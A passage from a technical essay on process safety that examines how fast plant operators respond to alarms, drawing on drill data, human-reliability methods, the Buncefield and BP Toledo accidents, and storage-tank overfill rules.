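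They also cut the communication in four different ways, three times each. The robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They say this matches the budget for the watchdog and the stop, but that budget is at most 1.2 seconds, so the slowest trial slightly exceeded it. Twelve trials are too few to show how often that would happen. Even if all 12 had met a chosen limit, the true share of stops that exceed it could be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

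The stop itself takes about nine-tenths of the 1.1 seconds and is the hardest part to guarantee. Its duration depends on the robot's balancing software, which has no safety certification, and on where the robot is in its stride. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Requiring a faster stop could make it fall, much as closing a valve too fast can burst a pipe.

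## Drills and human reliability data on how fast operators respond

Most of the trips described so far finish within about a minute. An operator usually needs several minutes to notice an alarm, decide what to do and do it. The check for an operator's response is much the same as for a trip: the delays must add up to less than the time available. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) describe such a check and report 98 timed drills at chemical plants. They work for the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that owns some of the methods in the paper.

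### Three delays and a deadline

Detection lasts from the moment the measured value passes its limit until the operator notices. Decision is the time the operator needs to work out what is wrong and choose a response, and action is the time needed to carry it out. Together they must take less than the maximum allowable response time (MART):

detection + decision + action < MART

MART runs from when the measured value reaches the alarm set point to the point of no return, after which the operator can no longer prevent the accident. Any delay before the alarm sounds uses up part of it, and so does a motor-driven valve that needs a minute to open after the operator presses the button. The operator also has to be safe before the MART ends, so if the valve is next to the reactor, the time to walk back counts too.

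In the earlier example of a reactor that loses its cooling pump, the alarm sounded at minute 8 and the vessel ruptured at minute 15. Suppose a second water supply can save the vessel if it is flowing by minute 14, which makes the MART 6 minutes. An operator who takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to decide and 2 to open the valve needs 8 minutes and fails the test. If an alarm on the coolant flow sounded half a minute after the pump stopped, the MART would be 13.5 minutes and the same operator would pass.

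Bridges and colleagues usually also want the MART to be no more than half the process safety time. That would cap it at 7.5 minutes in this example, so the 8-minute response would again be too slow, even with the early alarm.

How the operator learns of a problem can matter more than anything that happens afterwards. People in a staffed control room may notice an alarm within seconds. If the plant relies on someone spotting the fault during equipment rounds every four hours, Bridges and colleagues put the detection time at four hours or more. When detection depends on a laboratory sample, the detection time includes the interval between samples and the time to take the sample to the laboratory, wait for it to be analysed, analyse it and report the result.

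For the decision, they allow a fixed 5 minutes in a simple process where the operator has little to diagnose, and 10 minutes in a complex one. Both figures assume a clear alarm, people always nearby and a written troubleshooting guide. The guide covers what to do immediately, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Many companies put it into the control system, where the operator can open it with one click. If the fault is new to the operator and needs a real diagnosis, layer of protection analysis (LOPA) allows no credit for the response.

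### What the operators did in the drills

In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. The operator failed if the action was wrong or came after the MART. The drills took place on all shifts, mostly with little warning, at one site each in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. They covered 12 alarm responses:

| Company | Responses tested | Drills of each | Mean time | MART |
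| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 6 or 12 | 2.2 to 2.3 min | 10 min |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.9 to 6.3 min | 15 or 30 min |
| C | 6 | 10 | 4.9 to 7.0 min | 15 min |

No operator failed in any of the 98 drills, and the mean response time was 5.0 minutes. The slowest average response was to a low liquid level in a drum at company C, and it still took less than half its MART.

A run of passes still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate, especially if the run is short. If an operator fails with probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the drills leave plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

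p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Real alarms are also more stressful than drills. Bridges and colleagues advise doubling the error rate to allow for this, but the observed rate here is zero, and doubling zero changes nothing. It makes more sense to double the upper limit:

| Drills counted together | Number | Upper limit on failures | Doubled for stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One response at company B | 5 | 45% | 90% |
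| One response at company C | 10 | 26% | 52% |
| All of company A | 18 | 15% | 31% |
| All of company B | 20 | 14% | 28% |
| All of company C | 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| All three companies | 98 | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Operators are usually credited with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, which corresponds to a limit of 10 percent. None of the 12 responses meets that limit on its own drills. Company C barely meets it if its six responses are similar enough to count as one. Pooling all three companies gives the figure furthest below the limit, but it is the hardest to defend because a good result in Malaysia is weak evidence about training in Canada.

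The drills also began with the operator being handed a card. Bridges and colleagues state that the drills did not test whether anyone would notice the alarm. If operators missed one real alarm in ten, the PFD would be at least 0.1, however quickly they responded to the rest. The card also gave the MART, so the operators knew how long they had.

The paper is inconsistent about what the recorded times include. It describes the drills as measuring the time operators took to determine the response and execute it, which fits the procedure. Elsewhere it treats the drill time as the action alone. If that were right, adding 10 minutes for each decision would push the average times for seven of the 12 responses past their MART and leave at most six seconds for noticing the alarm in three others. With 5 minutes for each decision, all 12 would still fit within their MART.

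The drills also covered one alarm at a time. At company C's average speeds, an operator who handled the first and third alarms on its list in sequence would finish in 12.1 minutes, within the 15-minute MART. If the fourth alarm sounded at the same time, handling all three would take 18.2 minutes. A response time from a drill is therefore valid only when alarms are rare enough for the operator to start on each one immediately, and in some accidents they have arrived far too fast for that.

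### How many drills a plant needs

A plant that runs 29 drills without a failure can show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 percent. If it has to halve that limit to 5 percent to allow for stress, it needs 59 drills without a failure.

Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, calculates the drill time for a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarms that need a response. Testing every operator on every alarm once a year takes 2,600 drills. At 10 minutes each, that is about 22 hours per operator, or 1 percent of working time. Nuclear plants spend more time on this. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs nuclear plants in the United States, allocates 60 hours a year per person to demonstrating responses to critical alarms.

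Bridges would test a random sample instead. If all the operators and alarms are alike, 131 drills are enough, and the unit passes with up to seven failures, or up to three after allowing for stress. If the alarms fall into ten groups of 13, each group needs 91 drills, for a total of 910.

The smaller sample, 131 drills for 130 alarms, tests each alarm only about once, so a unit can pass even if one response never works. If a response depends on a valve that somebody has padlocked, for example, every operator would fail it, but it would probably add only one failure to the total. Sampling works better for measuring differences between operators than differences between alarms. Walking through every response at least once, to check that the valves move and the tools are there, would catch the padlocked valve.

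### The chance of a correct diagnosis

The 10-minute decision time comes from nuclear power. Bridges and colleagues cite Alan Swain's data from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. By their account, nuclear control room workers have a 90 percent chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have at least 10 minutes, and a 99 percent chance if they have 40.

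On those figures, operators need four times as long to make a tenth as many wrong diagnoses. The figures also imply that for an operator with 10 minutes, the chance of a wrong diagnosis alone equals the whole PFD of 0.1, which leaves no allowance for missing an alarm or turning the wrong valve. Operators can qualify for the usual credit in that time only if the diagnosis is easier than the ones Swain had in mind, as it should be when a clear alarm comes with a written response.

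It is less clear what the 90 percent covers. In the 2017 paper, Bridges applies the figure once to diagnosis alone, and once to detection, diagnosis and action together, citing internal plant records as well as Swain. The second claim is much stronger. An engineer building a safety case on either claim should start from the handbook's own table.

### Time, stress and fatigue as multipliers

SPAR-H, a worksheet method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, estimates the chance of an error from the working conditions. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the commission, reproduce the worksheets. A diagnosis starts with a 0.01 chance of failure and an action with 0.001. The analyst multiplies each by factors for eight conditions, including these three:

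| Condition | Level | Multiplier for diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | Too little | Failure is certain |
| | Barely enough, about two-thirds of nominal | 10 |
| | Nominal | 1 |
| | Extra, up to twice nominal and over 30 minutes | 0.1 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| | Extreme | 5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue | 5 |
| | Unfit | Failure is certain |

Time has the largest effect of the three. If a diagnosis nominally takes 15 minutes, cutting the time to 10 raises the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.1. High stress then makes it 0.2. If the operator is tired as well, the product is 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 5, or 1, but with three or more adverse factors SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the result below 1:

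chance of failure = base rate × product ÷ (base rate × (product − 1) + 1)

Here the product of the multipliers is 100, and the formula gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.5.

SPAR-H also explains why a second alarm for the same operator adds so little. Kelly and Boring's worksheet assumes that a crew that fails once will fail again if its second attempt comes soon afterwards in the same place. It counts even a different crew as moderately dependent on the first if both act at about the same time. If the second crew's basic chance of failure, P, is 0.01, its chance of failing once the first crew has failed is (1 + 6P) ÷ 7, or 0.15. Adding a second crew therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about seven, compared with a hundred if the crews' failures were independent.

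Bridges and colleagues have adapted SPAR-H for chemical plants, mainly by adding practice. Their base rate is 0.0008, for a task that someone performs many times a day. With N practices a year, counting both drills and real alarms, they multiply it by:

(250 ÷ N)^0.6 + 0.4 × (N ÷ 1,000)²

For one practice a year the factor is 27.5, so an operator in otherwise ideal conditions has a PFD of 0.022. Working at least 12 hours a day multiplies this by 5, to 0.11, so by this method a plant on 12-hour shifts that drills each operator once a year cannot take credit for their response. With two practices a year, the PFD on the same shifts is 0.072 and the plant can take the credit.

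The result is only as precise as its inputs. The 2017 paper's worked example gives a PFD of 0.079 for an operator who practises twice a year and has multipliers of 2 for fatigue and 3 for communication, but the formula as printed gives 0.087. This discrepancy matters little compared with the judgement involved in choosing a fatigue multiplier of 2 rather than 5.

Specialists have not settled whether to model human error as a base rate adjusted by multipliers. In 2006 the NRC asked its advisory committee and staff to evaluate the competing human reliability models and either propose a single one or say when to use each. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) describes the general method that resulted. The NRC has since reviewed the literature and interviewed the developers of such methods to evaluate the technical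 basis for separating base rates from modifiers. The multipliers are still useful for finding which condition increases error most, but a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.08 from a worksheet is weak evidence that the true figure is below 0.1.

### Rules of thumb

Many engineers skip the worksheet and apply a minimum time. The published minimums differ by a factor of six:

| Source | Minimum time for an operator |
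| --- | --- |
| Bridges and colleagues, response from the control room only | 5 minutes |
| Bridges and colleagues, response out in the plant | 10 minutes |
| Bridges and colleagues, credit on expert judgement alone | 15 minutes |
| Purdue University's LOPA slides | About 20 minutes |
| EEMUA's alarm guide, as Akintoye and Harrow cite it | 20 to 30 minutes |

Bridges and colleagues cite their own firm's database of protection layers for the 5- and 10-minute rules, which are minimums for considering an operator at all. A 5-minute MART cannot pass their own test because the decision alone takes 5 minutes in the simplest case. A plant would therefore have to support the claim with drills or a worksheet. They accept a PFD of 0.1 without that support only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, can act alone, and can see whether the action is working.

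The drills make the 20-minute rule look cautious. Ten of the 12 responses had a MART of 10 or 15 minutes, too short to get credit under the rule, yet operators passed all 88 drills of those ten. But a rule of thumb also has to cover what a card cannot test, such as an alarm that nobody notices for five minutes or a second problem on the other side of the plant. Twenty minutes is a sensible default for a plant that has never timed its operators, but a plant with its own drills, clear alarms and a low alarm rate has grounds for using less.

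Nuclear engineers tried to put such a rule into a standard, ANSI-N660, the forerunner of today's ANSI/ANS-58.8. While it was still a draft, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) outlined a programme to collect data from plant records and simulators to guide its time limits. For the first results, 24 groups of operators from three utilities each completed ten exercises in a simulated control room while a computer recorded their actions. The NRC reported that response times generally fell within the draft's limits. This is better evidence than a card drill in one respect, because the operators had to notice the event on their instruments. However, this finding does not give a failure rate, and people in a simulator know something is about to go wrong.

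### How much credit an operator can earn

Bridges and colleagues keep to the usual PFD of 0.1, a tenfold risk reduction, even where drills or worksheets suggest a lower value. They give no credit to an operator whose own mistake started the upset, because the fatigue, illness or faulty instruction that caused the mistake could still be present when the alarm sounds.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve the operator uses as one function, so the credit has to cover all four. If the function is credited with a PFD of 0.1 and the equipment has a PFD of 0.02, the operator can contribute at most about 0.08.

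If a company claims that an alarm with an operator reduces risk by up to a factor of ten, HSE classes the combination as a low-integrity function. The alarm still counts as "highly managed" and needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary alarms. If the company claims more than a factor of ten, HSE treats the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system (SIS), and the company has to meet IEC 61511.

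Engineers disagree about whether a person can be part of a safety instrumented system (SIS). One argument in favour is that the British edition of IEC 61511 allows it, according to HSE. An operator can also recognise a false alarm and avoid a spurious trip, which Bridges and colleagues consider the main attraction of human response. Some hazards also develop slowly, and if Swain's figures are right, an operator with 40 minutes misdiagnoses one event in a hundred, which could support a claim of more than tenfold risk reduction.

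A safety instrumented system (SIS) is designed to act without depending on anyone's attention, and IEC 61511 places no direct requirements on the individual operator. Engineers can specify, test and replace a valve, but they cannot predict how tired the night shift will be in three years. HSE warns that human reliability assessment must be applied by experts and is subject to user error, and its guidance does not specify what reliability to assign to the operator.

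The standard may permit the claim, but a plant would struggle to prove it. Suppose a company claims a factor of 20, a PFD of 0.05, and the equipment accounts for 0.02. The operators can then fail at most 3 percent of the time. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the plant would need 99 drills of that one function without a failure. The three companies together ran 98 drills across 12 functions. If stress doubles the error rate in a real emergency, the number needed rises to 199, and the plant would still have to show separately that operators notice the alarm. For most functions, an automatic trip is an easier way to get the second factor of ten.

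### When the task has to go to a trip

Like any layer that acts too late, an operator whose three delays add up to more than the MART earns no credit. The rule for automating follows directly:

if detection + decision + action ≥ MART, a trip has to do the task

The times in this sum should be ones that operators rarely exceed, because if the MART equalled their average time, roughly half the responses would come too late. Suppose operators with unlimited time choose and carry out the right action in 95 percent of cases. To keep the overall PFD at 0.1, they must also finish within the MART in at least 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 95 percent, of those cases. The plant therefore needs a time that only about one response in twenty exceeds. The 12 published averages do not provide it, since the slowest of ten responses averaging 7 minutes could take 8 minutes or 14.

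If a response fails the test, Bridges and colleagues suggest first shortening it, for example by replacing a hand valve out in the plant with a switch in the control room. An earlier threshold or a slower process also gives more time. If a person still cannot respond in time, they recommend an instrumented system because it responds faster. This trip must then pass its own test against the available response time.

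Their example hazard analysis uses both an automatic function and an operator response on one set of storage spheres. If the level gets too high, the automatic function closes the inlet valve. If it gets too low, an alarm alerts the operator, who has more than 60 minutes to switch to another sphere. The analysts accept the operator as a protection layer on condition that the plant writes a troubleshooting guide and every operator practises the response once a year.

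A long MART does not by itself justify leaving a task to a person. If the LOPA calculation requires a risk reduction factor of 100, an operator with an hour to respond still provides only 10, so the plant also needs a trip or another layer. Where an alarm and a trip guard against the same hazard, the operator has two deadlines. In the reactor example, the operator has about four minutes after the alarm to prevent a shutdown and six to prevent a rupture. A slow response usually results in lost production, because the trip shuts the reactor down first. If the trip fails, the operator has only what is left of the six minutes to prevent a rupture.

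## Accident investigations where the response came too late

An operator in a drill gets a card and knows at once that the time to respond has started, but in a real accident a failure can go unnoticed for hours. Investigators reconstruct those hours from instrument records, radio recordings and camera footage. Their reports can show when the failure began, when somebody could first have known about it, and when the accident happened.

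### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

Buncefield, in Hertfordshire, was the fifth largest fuel distribution depot in the UK. Early on a Sunday morning, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the depot, which could hold 6 million litres, and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, but more people might have been hurt on a working day, when the industrial estate next door was busier.

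The times come from two official accounts. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, an independent panel that supervised the investigation, issued an initial report in 2006. HSE and the Environment Agency, which together regulated the site as the Competent Authority, published *Buncefield* after the criminal trials ended.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18:50 | Petrol starts to flow into Tank 912 from a pipeline, at about 550 cubic metres an hour |
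| 01:30 | Staff finish a stock check and report nothing abnormal |
| 03:05 | The level gauge sticks, and its reading stops rising |
| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the tank roof |
| 05:38 | A camera records vapour flowing out of the walled basin around the tank |
| 05:46 | The vapour is about 2 metres deep and spreading in all directions |
| 05:50 to 06:00 | The flow into the tank rises to about 890 cubic metres an hour |
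| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the cloud explodes |

The Board calculated that the tank overflowed at about 05:20, but the Competent Authority puts it at 05:37. The later time better fits the amount of petrol that escaped, just over 250 cubic metres. At the recorded flow rates, about 254 cubic metres would have entered the tank between 05:37 and the explosion, compared with about 410 from 05:20. The match is not conclusive, because the investigators may have calculated one of these figures from the other.

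Measured from 03:05, the process safety time was 2 hours 32 minutes to the overflow, or 2 hours 56 minutes to the explosion. Even the shorter figure is five times the longest of the published minimum response times for an operator.

None of that time helped, because nobody in the control room knew anything was wrong. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. Tank 912 had three level alarms, but all three used the stuck gauge. The control room had only one screen for the tank gauges, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

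A supervisor who looked at the display might still have misunderstood it. The control room had no data on whether fuel was flowing through this pipeline or how fast, so a steady level reading could have meant that the delivery had stopped or gone to another tank. According to the Competent Authority, the supervisors seem to have been confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. Nobody told them when the flow rose shortly before the explosion.

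The stuck reading would also have given a poor estimate of the time left. According to ARIA, the French government's accident database, the gauge had stopped at two-thirds of capacity. Dividing the remaining 2,000 cubic metres by the flow gives 3 hours 38 minutes, which would have put the tank full at about 06:40. If 6 million litres was its true capacity and the flow was steady, the tank must have been about 77 percent full when the gauge stuck.

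Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. If that alarm had waited 15 minutes, to avoid sounding every time the gauge stuck briefly, it would have sounded at 03:20, with more than two hours left.

Stopping the flow would also have taken some effort. The screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop this pipeline, they had to telephone another terminal or activate a call point on a neighbouring company's site. Otherwise, the flow would stop only if the tank's independent high-level switch operated.

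Tanker drivers and members of the public eventually noticed the cloud and alerted the staff. The fire alarm button also started the firewater pump, and the Competent Authority thinks a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The Board's initial report had favoured an emergency generator in a nearby building as the ignition source. If the Competent Authority is right, starting the pump would have been harmless at 05:30 but set off the explosion at 06:01. A late response can therefore make things worse, so a designer has to check that the planned action is still safe at the end of the time allowed.

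### The switch without a padlock

The independent high-level switch was the depot's automatic trip, meant to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. A lid floated on the petrol inside the tank. When the lid reached the switch, it would lift a hanging weight, which would raise a magnet and operate the electrical contact.

A lever on the outside let a technician test the switch without filling the tank. Raising the lever simulated the lid reaching the switch, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back in service. The lever could also move below horizontal because the manufacturer sold the same switch for detecting low levels, but that position disabled a high-level switch.

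A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal between tests. The contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test or drop into it. A test meant to reveal faults in the trip could therefore disable it until the next test. A PFD of 0.01 for "a good automatic trip" may not account for this possibility. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

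The depot had also used tanks without working switches before. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank until a replacement switch arrived on 1 July. A busy petrol tank next to it had run for at least nine months with no such switch.

Meanwhile the gauge was failing far more often than any normal LOPA would assume. It stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, a rate of about 50 times a year instead of the usual 0.1 for a control loop. Suppose one sticking in ten happened during a delivery that nobody was watching closely. Even with a switch that worked 99 times in 100, the tank would have overflowed

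50 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.05 times per year

or once in 20 years. The supervisors often cured the symptom by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. They did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

### Toledo, 20 September 2022

Unlike the Buncefield control room, which had too few alarms, the one at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had far too many. The operators there still responded quickly to the alarm that mattered. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes how two operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire after draining flammable liquid onto the ground.

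The liquid was naphtha, a light product of crude oil. A leak that morning had shut down the unit that normally received it, leaving a storage tank as the only outlet. The crude oil tower was unstable for the rest of the day. Shortly after 5 p.m. an abrupt change in its feed started another upset, and the drum that collected the naphtha began to fill. The level in the drum rose from 65 to 89 percent in less than two minutes.

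| Time (p.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5:40 | The collecting drum reaches 89 percent, and a control room operator then opens a valve to send naphtha to an idle gas plant |
| 6:09 | The gas plant's tower overflows into a drum that should hold only fuel gas |
| 6:16 | The control room operator, seeing a level alarm, radios for someone to check the fuel gas drum |
| 6:17 | Operators outside begin draining it |
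| 6:20 | Black smoke shows that naphtha has reached a furnace |
| 6:27 | The shift coordinator calls for the refinery to shut down |
| 6:39 | A gas detector near the drum shows enough vapour to ignite |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 | A control room operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve |

People were beside the fuel gas drum opening drains eight minutes after the naphtha reached it, which was fast by the standard of the drills. But they were dealing with the overflow rather than its source, and nobody closed the valve feeding the overflow for another 47 minutes.

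The drains could not empty the drum as fast as liquid flowed in. BP estimated that the drain to the flare system could remove 9,792 barrels a day and the drain to the sewer 15,624, for a total of about 25,400. The measured flow into the gas plant was more than 18,700 barrels a day, and the refinery's next owner estimated that the valve could pass 30,000 barrels a day. The drum stayed full, and the brothers opened more outlets, including a two-inch valve meant for maintenance.

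The level readings were also misleading. One transmitter calculated the level from the liquid's pressure, and technicians had calibrated it for a watery solution. Naphtha is about 28 percent less dense, so the reading stuck at around 67 percent when the liquid had filled the measured span, and it never reached the highest alarm threshold. An automatic trip set to that threshold on the same transmitter would not have acted either. When the operators later opened a bleed valve on the transmitter, the reading fell to zero, which falsely suggested that the drum was emptying.

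A second instrument, the gas detector, worked, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. As with the lever at Buncefield, nobody had noticed. The horn beside the drum did sound, and it could be heard in a radio transmission at 6:40, six minutes before the fire.

The operators outside could see the liquid but did not know that the control room had sent naphtha to the gas plant, and the people who knew about the valve could not see the liquid. Several of the outside operators believed they were draining the usual watery solution, whose main danger was toxic gas, and the brothers wore breathing apparatus.

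### An alarm every twelve seconds

The refinery's control system recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., an average of one every 12 seconds, or 52 every ten minutes. CSB considers more than 10 alarms in ten minutes too many for a person to respond to effectively. If two operators had shared the alarms equally, each would still have had 26 every ten minutes.

Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for a simple decision. At that rate, one person could deal with 144 alarms in 12 hours, or about one in 26 of those recorded. Most of the others probably needed no separate decision, since one upset can set off dozens of alarms, but the operator first has to find the few that need one. One high-pressure alarm on the crude oil tower stayed active for about eight hours, so the evening shift could not tell from it that anything new had happened.

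An alarm flood therefore lengthens the detection time even when every alarm works. CSB concluded that with fewer alarms, the operators might have noticed the overflowing tower and stopped the flow. Fewer alarms might not have been enough, since the operators saw the alarm on the fuel gas drum and still misread its cause. After the accident, the new owner, Ohio Refining Company, began to measure alarm floods daily and monthly. CSB reports that the company also tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes, and CSB has closed its recommendation on alarm floods.

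The refinery had no automatic trip to stop this overflow, and having fewer alarms would not have changed that. It relied on alarms, operators and relief valves, although BP's own guidance on overfilling listed a SIF that shuts off or redirects the flow as one acceptable protection. The furnaces had automatic shutdowns, but these were downstream of the fuel gas drum and could act only once the liquid had entered the fuel pipes. A trip with Kenexis's default response time of 10 seconds would have acted well within the 11 minutes between naphtha first entering the drum and the first smoke, provided its level sensor worked reliably with naphtha.

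In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. CSB found similarities between the overflows there and at Toledo. An independent panel chaired by James Baker then examined BP's refineries. According to the Competent Authority's summary, the panel's report said that protection should not rely on operators responding to alarms, and that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring. Buncefield had an independent switch, but it did not work. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which followed in Britain, includes an appendix on automatic overfill protection. Toledo still depended on operators 17 years after Texas City.

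### Reluctance to stop

The Toledo operator opened the fatal valve partly to avoid a trip. If the collecting drum had overfilled, liquid could have reached a compressor and shut down another unit. He thought he could store the naphtha in the idle gas plant, and told CSB that "that way we don't trip the compressor off". Unnecessary trips are expensive, as in the steam system, and operators learn to prevent them. An operator trying to keep the plant running may therefore use the time before a trip to move the hazard somewhere that has no trip.

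Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers had discussed shutting down the crude oil unit or circulating oil through it without new feed. They decided to keep it running, although the tower had exceeded its pressure limit eight times by then. One participant wrote a summary that nobody sent, and CSB found no evidence that the evening shift heard about the options. A control room operator later described the evening's trouble as a "normal upset" and remembered thinking "we can get this".

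Buncefield's supervisors understood that the pipeline filling Tank 912 with petrol had priority over the one they controlled, because slowing or stopping the Tank 912 line could bring a financial penalty.

In the morning leak at Toledo, operators lost the chance to act while they waited for permission. A relief valve was opening and closing so violently that its pipework shook. At 7:48 a.m. operators outside asked to bypass that section, but the coordinator in the control room did not agree at first. About six minutes later the pipe began to leak, too close to the bypass valve for anyone to reach it. The coordinator approved the request at 7:55, and at 8:12 a drain connection broke off. The CSB thinks that bypassing the section might have prevented the break, and with it the shutdown that destabilised the refinery for the rest of the day.

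### Hours, or only minutes

These cases suggest that the process often allows hours, and that people lose the time because nobody knows it is running or because the automatic layer is out of service. Buncefield fits both halves of that claim. The others fit less well:

| Accident | From failure to accident | From warning to accident | Automatic protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buncefield | 2 h 56 min after the gauge stuck | 23 min after vapour appeared on camera | Fitted but disabled |
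| Toledo, evening | At most 66 min after the valve opened | 30 min after the radio call | None on the flow into the fuel gas drum |
| T2 Laboratories | Unknown | 10 min after the telephone call | Rupture disk set too high |

The operators at Toledo had hours to respond if we count from the morning's leak, but only about an hour if we count from when one of them opened the valve that sent naphtha to an idle plant. Counting from the leak is defensible because the refinery could have shut down the crude oil unit at any time that day, but at noon nobody could have predicted the naphtha transfer. Once the valve was open, the operators knew something was wrong, but they lost the hour because they had misidentified the cause. At T2, the operators knew they had a cooling problem, but ten minutes was too short for them to solve it.

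Each kind of delay needs a different remedy. More time does not help if nobody detects the failure. If the gauge on Tank 912 had stuck two hours earlier, the supervisors would have had two more hours to respond but still would not have noticed the problem. An alarm for when the level and flow readings disagreed would have helped, as would a working trip. At Toledo, a larger fuel gas drum might have given the operators time to find the open valve, although a trip would have been more reliable.

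### The upsets that leave no report

Accident reports cannot show how often operators or trips fail, because investigators seldom write a report about an upset that somebody stopped. Suppose operators at one plant stop 98 of every 100 upsets and operators at another stop 50. Every accident report from either plant will describe operators who did not respond in time. The rate also needs the successes:

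failure rate = upsets not stopped ÷ (upsets stopped + upsets not stopped)

Buncefield's gauge provides a rare estimate of that denominator. If the 14 stickings include the last one, the supervisors or the contractor dealt with 13 and one led to an accident, a failure rate of 7 percent. That is slightly better than the 10 percent engineers usually assume for an operator, but it does not show that the depot's arrangements were adequate. One failure in 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 30 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some of the 13 may also have happened when the tank was not filling and no response was needed.

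Near misses can be just as hard to find. In 2019 naphtha overflowed at Toledo by the same route, through the gas plant into the fuel gas drum, without killing anyone. CSB describes that event at length because a fatal one followed. Even serious explosions can escape notice. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* opens with its chairman admitting that the Board had accepted a common view that Buncefield was unprecedented. The Board soon learned of incidents elsewhere with large clouds of petrol vapour.

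Hindsight also distorts the reports by making the alarm that mattered look hard to miss. An investigator knows which of 3,712 alarms it was and can put it in a short timeline, but the operator saw it among all the others.

A plant can collect much of the missing evidence itself. Its control system can record each time a measurement passes an alarm point, what the operator did, and whether a trip followed. Staff then have to judge which trips were spurious and which upsets would have ended in an accident. If a plant logged 60 real upsets in five years, and operators stopped 54 of them and the trip stopped the other six, the operators' failure rate would be 10 percent. The six successes would be much weaker evidence of the trip's reliability, since a trip that failed a third of the time would still have a 9 percent chance of working six times in a row.

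## Storage tank overfill rules that set levels by response time

In a reactor, the time available for a response depends mainly on the chemistry. The owner of a storage tank can choose it, because liquid enters at a known rate and leaving more empty space at the top gives a person or a valve more time to stop the flow:

empty space = filling rate × response time

This space costs money because operators must leave it empty in normal use. Two sets of rules apply the formula. The American Petroleum Institute's *Overfill Prevention for Storage Tanks in Petroleum Facilities* (2020), usually known as API 2350, lets owners choose between relying on people and installing automatic valves, provided the remaining risk is acceptable. British guidance that followed the Buncefield explosion calls for automatic protection on large petrol tanks. The institute charges for its standard, so most public descriptions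 of it come from equipment makers and consultants, and these descriptions don't always agree.

### Working down from the overflow

API 2350 uses the term levels of concern for the important heights in a tank. An engineer starts with the highest and works down:

| Level of concern | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Critical high | The highest level the liquid can reach without overflowing or damaging the tank |
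| Automatic overfill prevention system (AOPS) level | An automatic system, if the tank has one, starts to stop the flow |
| High-high | An alarm tells the operator to stop the flow immediately |
| Maximum working level | The highest level to which operators may routinely fill the tank |

Processing Magazine's *Tank Overfill ‘Levels of Concern’ and Recommended Actions* describes the fourth edition and adds a minimum working level, which is not relevant to overfilling.

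Critical high can be well below the rim because many tanks have a roof that floats on the liquid, and this roof may hit something before the liquid can spill. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance, gives an example of a tank with a wall 22 metres high. The floating roof, its seals and a small clearance take up 1.6 metres, so the overfill level, the British term for critical high, is 20.4 metres.

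Suppose a tank is 30 metres across, has a critical high level of 15 metres and receives 1,000 cubic metres an hour. Its cross-section is 707 square metres, so the level rises 1.41 metres an hour. If the operator needs 15 minutes to stop the flow, another 250 cubic metres will enter and raise the level by 0.35 metres. The high-high alarm therefore has to sound at 14.65 metres or lower.

The volume of this gap does not depend on the tank's width. In a tank 60 metres across, 15 minutes of filling still takes up 250 cubic metres but raises the level only 9 centimetres.

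The calculation has to use the fastest possible filling rate. The late rise in flow at Buncefield, for example, would have cut a 15-minute gap to about 9 minutes. API 2350 requires the owner to review the levels when the flow rate changes, and at least every five years.

The second gap, between the maximum working level and the high-high alarm, must also match a response time. If the site used 15 minutes for both gaps, operators would normally leave 500 cubic metres of the example tank empty. They are not allowed to rely on the high-high alarm or the automatic system to stop routine deliveries, because every delivery would then depend on a backup.

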